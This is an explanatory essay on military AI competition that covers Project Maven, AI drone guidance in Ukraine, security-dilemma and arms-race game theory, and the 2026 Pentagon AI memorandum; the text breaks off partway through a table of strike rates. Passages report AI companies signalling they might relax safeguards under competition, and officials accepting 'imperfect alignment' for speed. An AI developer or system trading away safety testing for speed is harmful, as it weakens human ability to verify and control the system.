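# Military AI competition: why states feel pressure to keep pace, and how AI differs from nuclear weapons and missiles

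## Military AI and the terms of the debate

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is armed forces' use of computer systems for work that once needed a human mind, such as picking out vehicles in aerial video or steering a drone through the last seconds of its flight. The United States, China, Russia and many smaller powers are investing in it. Many officials and scholars believe that none of these states can safely stop while the others continue. They often add that governments cannot limit AI as they have limited nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, because no state has a monopoly on AI and private companies do most of the work to improve it.

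The term "AI" is hard to define. The political scientist Michael Horowitz takes it to mean "tasks conducted by machines that people used to believe required human intelligence". The words "used to" matter because beliefs about which tasks require intelligence have changed. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that scholars once thought only a "smart" computer could win at chess, and later at the board game Go. Each time a machine won, people reclassified the feat as ordinary programming.

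Most current systems rely on machine learning. In older, rule-based software, a programmer writes out the if-then steps. In machine learning, engineers run a program on many examples and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the data. This process is called training, and it produces a model that engineers can run on new inputs. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) gives the example of a model that labels an image as a jeep, truck, tank, or none of these. A large language model is a much bigger machine-learning model trained on text.

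### What militaries use AI for

By 2017 the Pentagon had millions of hours of video and too few analysts to watch it, so it set up Project Maven, the best-known American military AI project, to build software that would spot objects in drone footage. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, one of the project's leaders, described the plan in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The software would start with 38 classes of object relevant to the fight against Islamic State. Cukor hoped it would eventually let one analyst do two or three times as much work.

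Maven has since become a tool for planning and decision support. The Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, combines separate data streams and intelligence reports for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. In 2024 a five-year contract opened it to thousands of users at five of the military's joint commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and a wider Marine Corps licence took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. That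 figure, about 340 a day, does not separate the software's contribution from that of the aircraft, munitions and planners, and the user counts show only how many people have access.

Drone guidance is a much smaller piece of engineering. In Ukraine, Russian jammers cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Grossman and Goldman describe the reported Ukrainian answer, known as "pixel-lock". While the drone is still outside jamming range, the pilot marks the target in the camera image and hands over control. For each new video frame, the onboard model scores patches of the picture by how likely each is to be the target, and the drone's software picks a position from those scores and steers towards it. After the handover, the drone no longer depends on a radio link that can be jammed. The technique dates from the 1970s, when only more expensive weapons carried it. The American firm Auterion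 and the Ukrainian firm Vyriy Drone have since been able to put it on mass-produced drones.

In cyber operations, AI helps find software flaws, which defenders can repair and attackers can use to break in. In August 2016, a program named Mayhem beat six other computers to win the Cyber Grand Challenge, an American contest between machines. In the spring of 2026, Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found critical weaknesses that had been in software for years. Grossman and Goldman note that smaller, specialised models found some of the same weaknesses.

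Logistics draws less attention, and the examples are mostly trials and hopes. Hlad's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) reports that the Marines are testing a "logistics decision engine" across the Pacific theatre. General Randall Reed, who heads US Transportation Command, wants AI-trained troops to help replace predictable supply routes with randomised ones that are harder to attack. Reed also warned, in DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026), that an enemy could manipulate the algorithms and lead planners into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting.

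### Why the comparison is with electricity

Software that serves both air strikes and budgets does not fit the usual idea of a weapon. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) sorts technologies by what people design them to do. A telegraph connects people in different places, a railway carries things, and a missile damages a target. Electricity and the internal combustion engine are instead "enabling technologies", because they have no single purpose and go into many other machines. Horowitz also puts AI in this category. It can direct a robot or a drone, interpret information, or help coordinate a whole operation, and the underlying task is often the same in civilian life. For example, software that tags holiday photographs and software that tags drone video both do rapid image identification.

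Governments cannot count AI as easily as they count missiles. Horowitz gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone that a pilot flies remotely. A version flown by an algorithm would look identical from outside because only the software would differ. Giving up AI would also be unlike giving up a missile, because a government that renounced AI altogether would lose better maintenance schedules and faster paperwork. Beijing seems to see AI similarly. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026) described China's aim as using AI across a wide range of sectors, and said that its policymakers were not trying to reach human-level "artificial general intelligence".

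The analogy with electricity suits AI as a whole better than any one product. A drone with pixel-lock guidance, for example, is a weapon that a government can buy, count or ban like any other. Horowitz also acknowledged that the most important military applications might have no civilian counterpart, in which case they would spread more slowly than electricity did.

People often confuse the terms *general-purpose* and *dual-use*. A *general-purpose technology* has uses across the whole economy, while a *dual-use* technology has both civilian and military uses. A uranium enrichment plant is dual-use because it can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but it is not general-purpose. AI is both dual-use and general-purpose, and stealth technology, which hides aircraft from radar, is neither.

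*Compute* is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Training a model takes a great deal of compute, far more than running it, so a country that could not have trained a model may still be able to use it. For armed forces, the security of the machines matters as well as their number. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. It has asked Congress to fund government-owned data centres under a programme called "AI Arsenal".

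A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as better ones appear. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, which lets anyone download, run and modify it. American companies tend to keep their models proprietary and charge for access, while Chinese developers have gained influence by giving away models such as DeepSeek, according to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Selina Xu, cited in The Week's *Is China winning the AI race?* Developers can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, whereas they can cut off customers who pay for access to a proprietary one.

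*Proliferation* is the spread of a weapon, or of the means to make it, to states or groups that lacked it. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology and of the skill to use it, through trade, copying or independent invention. Railways diffused across nineteenth-century Europe because merchants wanted to ship goods, and armies then used them to move troops. The choice of word tends to imply a policy, because "proliferation" suggests a supplier who could refuse to supply, while diffusion may involve no such supplier.

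### From an open letter to talk of an arms race

The public argument took shape in July 2015, when AI and robotics researchers released an open letter on autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), now signed by more than 34,000 people, warned that if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". The signatories argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear arms, need no costly or scarce raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and terrorists and warlords would get them in time. People have repeated this contrast ever since. The signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and cited as precedents the treaties against chemical and biological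 weapons, which chemists and biologists had broadly supported.

Less than two years later, the Pentagon started from a similar worry about rivals and chose speed. On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work's reason was the need "to maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", and the department had to "move much faster". That summer Cukor told a technology conference, "We are in an AI arms race", but placed the race in industry, among the big internet companies. Cukor said the Pentagon could get the systems it needed only with commercial partners alongside. (One early partner, Google, later withdrew.)

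The most famous line in the debate comes from Vladimir Putin, who said in a talk opening the Russian school year on 1 September 2017, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) also reports less-noticed parts of the talk, in which Putin called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and promised that Russia, if it led, would share its know-how with the world as it shares nuclear technology. Putin treated a monopoly on AI as possible, whether or not his promise was sincere.

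Talk of an arms race then became routine, as did objections to it. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argues that military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race. He thinks "security dilemma" describes the situation better, because steps that one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* objects on political grounds, noting that opponents of regulation in the United States had used the supposed race to argue against a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms. Grossman and Goldman accept that militaries are "racing to deploy AI" but call it "the wrong race", because in their view militaries win by having good data and a model that works inside an operational system.

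Writers still use the phrase "arms race". On 12 April 2026 The New York Times published an article headlined "Mutually Automated Destruction: The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the article as being about the accelerating global race to build autonomous weapons and how countries are bringing them into modern warfare. In June the historian Niall Ferguson wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that there were two races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. He judged that only money and physical limits constrained either.

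### The argument as three claims

With the slogans removed, the case that states must compete in military AI, and cannot contain it, comes to this:

1. Militaries cannot refrain. A state that gives up military AI while its rivals pursue it will end up at a disadvantage it cannot accept.
2. No state has a monopoly. The knowledge, the models and the parts have already spread so widely that no government, or small group of governments, can keep them from everyone else.
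3. Firms drive progress. Companies in pursuit of civilian customers do most of the work of advancing AI, so governments would not stop it by restraining their own weapons programmes.

These three claims fit together less well than people usually suggest. The claim about refraining is meant to explain why states want AI, and the other two why nobody can stop them from getting it. "Knowledge is leaky", as an essay in Lawfare puts it, and a leader who speeds up often helps competitors to catch up. But if AI leaks quickly, being first brings little lasting benefit, and states have much less reason to hurry. Horowitz's 2018 article sets out two possibilities. If military AI stays close to commercial AI, it will spread fast and early adopters will gain only a short lead. If it depends on specialised defence research, or on computing power that only the richest can afford, the lead will last and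 states that fail to adapt will be at a greater disadvantage. But then a few states would have something they could withhold from others, which weakens the claim that AI cannot be contained.

Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that a military may lose little by adopting the technology second but a great deal by never adopting it. This supports a duty to keep pace, but not Putin's claim about ruling the world, which depends on a lasting lead.

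Whether a claim about military AI is true also depends on which system the speaker means. Pixel-lock runs on a cheap drone, Maven needs secure networks and years of military data, and a frontier model needs enormous compute to train, so a claim that AI depends on scarce inputs could be true of the frontier model but false of the drone. "Refrain" can also mean different things. Signatories of the 2015 open letter asked states to forgo one class of weapon, not all military AI, which they wrote could make battlefields safer for civilians. A state could do as they asked and still use software to route its trucks.

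## How a rival's progress creates pressure to keep pace

A government that does not want to use AI in war may still build military AI because it fears that another government will. This is a security dilemma, and the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of how one works in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, so each state arms for its own safety. This alarms other states, which arm in response and give the first state a reason to arm further, even if none of them wants a war.

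Britain, for example, needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any navy that could do so could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended. Jervis also found this reasoning in a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the lines would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum recommended building. It left out the case in which neither side built a railway, which Jervis thought strongly biased the analysis.

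Jervis thought the pressure to keep pace comes mostly from the fear of being exploited, of holding back while the other side does not. The pressure is weaker on a state that could survive being cheated, because it can wait and see. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb believed the United States was in this position. The programme's supporters answered that if the Russians got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

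The pressure to keep pace also depends on whether attack is easier than defence. If defence costs less, each side can answer a build-up with a smaller one, and the competition subsides. Most scholars conclude that an advantage for the attacker makes the world more dangerous, although Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, uses a formal model to argue that it can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions. Finally, the pressure eases if states can tell a rival's defensive arms from its offensive ones, which is hard to do with AI. The US National Security Agency has been using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses both in American military networks and in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article from August 2026 carried by The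 Philadelphia Inquirer. An official in Beijing who learned that the agency had the model would not know which use to plan for, and would be wise to plan for both.

Arming can still be the right choice. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself in its circumstances. Sometimes it is, even if it provokes a response or a war. Glaser considers an arms race dangerous when the build-up suits the state's situation badly and leaves it less secure. Making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, since a weaker rival may be easier to deter. The harm comes from the rival's response. If it cancels the gain, both sides have spent money for nothing, and if the new weapons also make war faster or harder to stop, both are worse off than when they started.

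How a state should respond to a rival's progress depends largely on what the rival wants. In *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser distinguishes a greedy state from an insecure one. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state with greater strength and visible resolve. The same policy can backfire against an insecure state by confirming the fear that led it to arm. A rival's AI programme is poor evidence of its motives, since both kinds of state would want one.

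### What a state can see of a rival's software

A government that wants to keep pace has to judge how far its rival has advanced, which is harder with AI than with missiles. Sarah Kreps, in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that the important progress is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Developers can copy code, hide it, or show only selected parts. Tests of a model's abilities are also imprecise and often wrong, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Two governments can therefore assess the same technology and disagree about who is ahead, and in a crisis both might expect to win.

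Kreps argues that if uncertainty makes states assume the worst, the most prolonged danger is the uncertain period before very capable AI arrives, and getting through it quickly and openly would be safer than prolonging it. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors in a hurry cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on governments being open enough to let others observe benchmark results and the scale of training runs. Yet Kreps concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage. This is a reason to doubt that a fast race would be open.

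### Competition in speed

In May 2016, Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who later set up Project Maven, raised a harder case at the Atlantic Council, in which American machines help humans decide while a competitor "go[es] to Terminators", the autonomous killing machines of the films. He asked how the United States would respond if the Terminators turned out to decide faster, "even if they're bad".

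A commander would normally reject a machine that makes worse decisions than a human. But if the enemy's machine acts before a human can decide, the human's better decision may come too late to matter. The slower side then has a reason to take its own people out of the process, although it would have preferred that both sides keep them in. Once both sides automate, neither has a speed advantage and both have less control. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre calls this a classic security dilemma. Some Chinese scholars have expressed a similar idea, writing about a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions.

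Stock markets have already had a similar problem. Automated trading in milliseconds has contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices swing sharply before anyone can intervene. Regulators responded by adding circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too quickly. States at war have no regulator to do this, as Scharre notes, so they would have to agree on any similar safeguard themselves.

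Other considerations weaken the pressure to keep pace. Officers want weapons that do what they expect, and a machine that consistently makes bad decisions at high speed can quickly lose a battle. Speed also matters more for some tasks than others. Ships already need automatic defences against incoming missiles because a sailor cannot react in time, but a general planning next month's supplies gains little from deciding in a millisecond. Work himself told Breaking Defense (2017), "We are not going to design weapons that decide what target to hit." The safeguard he had in mind was the Pentagon's slow and much-derided testing, which would show that machines did what their operators expected "reliably and repeatedly".

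### A two-state game

People often describe this situation as a prisoner's dilemma. For example, Capri (2026) writes in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* that the United States and China would both be safer with restraint in military AI, yet each accelerates to avoid falling victim to the other. Whether the description fits depends on the payoffs, as a small example shows. The numbers are invented for illustration and represent only how much a state would like each outcome.

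| | Rival restrains | Rival develops |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **State develops** | 4 | 2 |

The table gives one state's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed. If the rival shows restraint, the state gets 4 by developing and 3 by showing restraint. If the rival develops, the state gets 2 by developing and 0 by showing restraint. Developing is better in both cases, so the state does not need to guess what the rival will do. Both states therefore develop and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint.

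The result rests heavily on the 4. It assumes that a state would rather be the only one with military AI than live in a world where nobody has it. Suppose instead that going it alone is worth only 2.5, because the systems are expensive and accident-prone, or because the lead would not last. The state would now restrain if it were sure that the rival would too. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the rival's restraint:

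- Restraining is worth 3*p* on average.
- Developing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which comes to 2 + 0.5*p*.

Restraint is the better choice when *p* is above 0.8. The game is now what Jervis, borrowing a story from Rousseau, calls a Stag Hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Hunters who work together will catch a stag, which all of them want most, but each will chase a rabbit if he suspects the others are about to. When they fail, the cause is a lack of trust rather than conflicting interests.

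If a state that holds back can catch up quickly, by copying its rival or buying from the same companies, then holding back alone is unpleasant but survivable, and worth 1.5 instead of 0. The expected value of holding back becomes 1.5 + 1.5*p*, while developing is still worth 2 + 0.5*p*. The threshold for *p* falls to 0.5, so a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is even slightly more likely than not to do the same. If catching up were so easy that holding back alone was worth more than 2, the state should hold back whatever its rival did.

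The game quantifies the tension between the claims that states must hurry and that nobody can stop AI from spreading. If AI spreads easily, a state loses little by waiting. Jervis made the general point decades ago that when a state loses little by being exploited, it can wait to see what its rival does instead of having to move at the same time.

Easy diffusion does not necessarily remove the pressure to keep pace. Raising the laggard's payoff from 0 to 1.5 changes nothing if developing alone is still worth 4, because developing remains better whatever the rival does. To remove the pressure, quick copying must also shrink the leader's gain. It probably does, because a lead that others can copy will not last long, but even a short lead is enough for a state that plans to use it at once. Jervis noted that when wars are quick, even rich states cannot count on catching up, because the fighting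 will be over before their factories have supplied the army. Catching up also takes time because a military must learn to use a model after obtaining it.

Diffusion also increases the number of rivals. If one defector is enough to expose everyone else, and each of five rivals has an independent 0.9 probability of showing restraint, the probability that all five do so is about 0.59. That is above the threshold of 0.5 but well below 0.8. When technology spreads easily, a state loses less by waiting, but universal restraint becomes less likely. Which effect is larger varies by system.

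The game is also played only once, whereas real governments deal with each other repeatedly. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the only rational move. Jervis observes that if play goes on indefinitely, a state has something to lose by defecting, and the problem comes to resemble a Stag Hunt. Agreements can help by changing the payoffs or giving each side better grounds for its estimate of *p*.

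### Racing and safety

States choose how carefully to develop AI as well as whether to develop it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model the choice of how careful to be. They assume that the first true AI will be so powerful that finishing first matters a great deal, and that a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, set at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. A team's score is *c* − *s*, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

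A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter *μ* measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. When *μ* is large, a team gains little by taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so its expected gain is *seε*/*μ*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, an expected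 loss of *ε*/*n*. The equilibrium is where the gain and the loss balance, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or total safety if that figure is above 1.

With *μ* set at 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
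| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. The race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity, so a leader with a rival close behind takes few precautions. A team that does not know where it stands lacks this reason to cut corners.

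Kreps wants rivals to see more of each other's progress, out of concern that governments will guess wrongly and assume the worst. In the model, every team understands the odds and nobody misjudges anyone's intentions, so knowing more about rivals' progress only intensifies the competition. Greater openness could both reduce misjudgments and intensify competition between Washington and Beijing, and the model doesn't show which effect is stronger. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

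The model suits some kinds of AI better than others. It has one finish line and one winner, which might describe a race to *superintelligence*, AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. Drone guidance has no finish line, and a side that is behind this year can be ahead next year. *To regulate or not* (2019) is somewhat closer to this case because it models a race of many rounds, in which teams earn money from their products along the way. Teams that skip precautions may get caught and earn nothing for that round.

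There is some evidence that AI companies feel this pressure. Brundage noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers got between a few days and a few weeks. Brundage thinks better testing methods explain only part of the change, because companies were still releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

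Later models differ on whether a state can rationally stop competing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. In this model, a state that pauses for safety loses ground, so all sides cut safety to the minimum. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, because the formula contains no penalty for an accident.

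*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes the risk of an accident and still finds a "suicide region", in which states race although they know that the technology may ruin them. According to a Lowy Institute essay, they race because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. A state that expects its rival to go ahead will face the danger whether it races or not, so it ignores the danger when deciding, even though a second racer can increase that danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, competition makes the winner careless.

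The most direct challenge comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, who give two states a choice between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for racing. Four situations come out of it:

- If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause.
- If both fear a rival's lead more, both race. This is likeliest when they are almost level.
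- In between, both would prefer a joint pause but neither trusts the other, as in the Stag Hunt.
- Sometimes the leader pauses and the laggard races, because it sees a chance to overtake.

A pause is easier to sustain when winning brings less advantage, or when neither state is sure that superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues think that fear of losing control is rising, and cite open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what a defence ministry believes. Two of the seven authors list affiliations with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model shows that racing is not always the rational choice, but it cannot show which of the four situations the world is in.

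### The reasoning in Washington

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, sent senior commanders and officials an AI strategy for the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The memorandum makes the case for speed more bluntly than most academic models (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future", "and therefore speed wins". He judged moving too slowly to be a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", and said the department had to accept this.

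*Alignment* usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers and users intend. Hegseth did not define "imperfect alignment", which could cover anything from a chatbot that misreads an order to a system that escapes control. Either way, the instruction resembles the decision Armstrong and colleagues describe to accept a lower *s* for a better chance of winning.

The rest of the memorandum turns this into administrative rules. The department must be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and a supplier's ability to meet that deadline becomes a "primary procurement criterion". A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war". Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate,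 though Work had relied on that process in 2017 to keep machines predictable.

Some of this is a fair and ordinary complaint about bureaucracy, since a department that takes two years to approve a model will always be using an old one. But slow procurement does not prevent careless testing. Scharre gives the example of the F-35 fighter, which took 25 years from conception to first deployment and still went into production before its first test flight. With the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, schedule pressure led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline for the rush. Programmes can cut corners without pressure from a foreign rival, so haste at the Pentagon does not by itself prove that the security dilemma is at work.

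Hegseth's memorandum is also oddly vague about the rival. The unclassified text refers to "adversaries" without naming any or estimating what they have built. Hegseth writes that the United States is ahead and treats the lead as a reason to accelerate, whereas in Jervis's account a state with a comfortable lead can safely wait. Accelerating makes sense if the lead is small, but the memorandum does not give its size. The 30-day clock starts when a company releases a product, not when an enemy does something. Like the 1903 railway memorandum, Hegseth's does not discuss the case in which both sides hold back.

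The same reasoning appeared in the dispute over Anthropic's Mythos model. The Pentagon had banned the company's products after a disagreement over how the military could use them, but the National Security Agency kept testing Mythos. A senior official who had recently left the government told The New York Times that shutting down its use would have been "unilateral disarmament". This implies that the United States would have been the only player in the game to hold back, with a payoff of 0. The claim had some basis, since agency officials argued that without Mythos they would find it far harder to repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. But disarmament normally means giving up a class of weapon, and here it would have meant giving up one company's product while the Pentagon was replacing that company's models with other frontier models.

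More than 1,300 AI workers have called for the United States to slow down AI development. People in the Trump administration and elsewhere have answered, "What about China?" The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that they fear losing a lead they estimate at roughly six months. A six-month lead could matter a great deal in hacking, where an attacker may need only days to exploit a flaw before the defender repairs it. It matters much less for software that takes an army years to work into its routines.

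### How Beijing may see it

Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and warn that an American rush to build it first could provoke China to race. Some Chinese officials have privately raised the idea of arms control for AI. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told The New York Times that Beijing seems more interested in talking about AI than about nuclear weapons or missile defence, because it sees a gap in AI that may favour the United States. Worry about falling behind can therefore lead a state to seek limits on AI as well as to build it.

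The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, treats that interest as a reason for suspicion. It argues that American courts would enforce a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed it, and that China, being behind, gains by slowing everyone else down. It cites as precedents Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under Cold War arms control. In terms of the game, NIPP puts *p* close to zero, and at that level a state should develop unless it would lose almost nothing by waiting.

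Russia's published reasoning has focused on the danger of a monopoly in AI. Putin's 2017 warning against one reflects the fear of being the only country to hold back, as seen by a country that did not expect to lead. Chinese planners have grounds for a similar fear. Hegseth states in his memorandum that the United States means to extend its lead and will accept more risk to do it. A planner who takes that at face value has little reason to set *p* higher than NIPP does.

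## What AI adds in war and what a military needs to use it

The payoffs in the two-state game were only illustrations. A state's actual loss from holding back depends on how much AI helps an enemy that has it. The wars in Ukraine and Iran offer some evidence, but the side with the better software often also has more aircraft, drones or satellites, and defence ministries seldom publish results that would separate the software's effect from theirs.

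### Drones in Ukraine

The clearest measurement of what AI adds comes from drones that steer themselves to the target. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research centre, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from roughly 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for $300 each. If the drone itself costs $700, an army without the module spends about $4,700 for every drone that arrives, assuming a 15 per cent success rate. With the module, at 75 per cent, it spends about $1,300. However, a drone that reaches its target may not destroy it, and Steckler notes that the strikes remain imprecise.

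Low prices made drones cost-effective even before AI improved their guidance. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, compares the Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, with first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through video goggles. One Javelin costs as much as more than 130 of these drones, which have over four times its range. If only one drone in ten succeeds, the low end of the range CSIS gives for drones without AI, the same money still buys 13 hits. Better guidance might multiply the hits by about five.

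Drones now cause most Russian casualties, as artillery used to, and most drones still have a human pilot. Ukraine builds about four million drones a year and trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. One analyst Steckler quotes attributes at least 80 per cent of a mission's success to the pilot's skill. Connecting a drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable also defeats jamming without any AI. A cable drone from the Ukrainian firm SkyFall won the first phase of the Pentagon's drone competition with 99.3 points out of 100. An army could still fight a drone war without guidance software, though it would lose some capability.

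Russia's best-known example is the Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and explodes. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, counts about 2,800 Lancet strikes up to mid-2024 and puts the cost of each drone at $30,000–$35,000. The paper reports a hit rate of 77.7 per cent, which is Russia's own claim. The rate doesn't show how much the onboard software contributed, since other drones often found the target first and passed on its position.

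Evidence on data analysis in Ukraine is thinner, and nobody has published a before-and-after figure like the one for navigation. Davis reports that Ukrainian forces use AI to spot and track enemy vehicles, and that developers train the models on the video that pilots use to fly drones. Most of this computing happens at a ground station, because a drone carrying a powerful AI chip and a spare battery would have about ten seconds of computing time. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was in use "virtually everywhere" but could make mistakes. The head of The Fourth Law said in January 2026 that progress on swarms, in which many drones coordinate among themselves, was "overstated".

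### Language models in Venezuela and Iran

American forces reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the early-2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude's role is not public, so the raid is evidence of little beyond the military's access to a commercial model.

More is known about the campaign against Iran. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how image-recognition models search live satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The user picks one, compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen. Staff previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Claude lets analysts ask questions in ordinary language and can look for patterns across thousands of detections.

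The claimed gains in speed are large. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said image recognition had raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and language models had raised it to 5,000. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched a celebrated targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had drawn on more than 2,000 staff.

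Processing a target is only one part of bombing it. American forces hit an average of about 340 targets a day in Iran, and Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after the campaign settled down. If staff could process close to 5,000 a day, something else limited the number of strikes, such as a shortage of aircraft, bombs or targets worth hitting. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

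Earlier campaigns also suggest that software explains only part of the pace. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) collects the figures the American and Israeli militaries have announced. The table compares most of them with the American total for Iran. The daily averages are approximate, and militaries do not all count targets the same way.

| Campaign | Targets announced | Average per day |
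|---|---|---|
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, first six months | 3,000 | 17 |
| Israel in Gaza, first 23 days, 2023 | 11,000 | 478 |
| Israel in Lebanon, two months, 2024 | 12,500 | 200 |
| United States in Yemen, 52 days, 2025 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Israel in Iran, 12 days, 2025 | 900 | 75 |
| United States in Iran, 38 days, 2026 | 13,000 | 340 |

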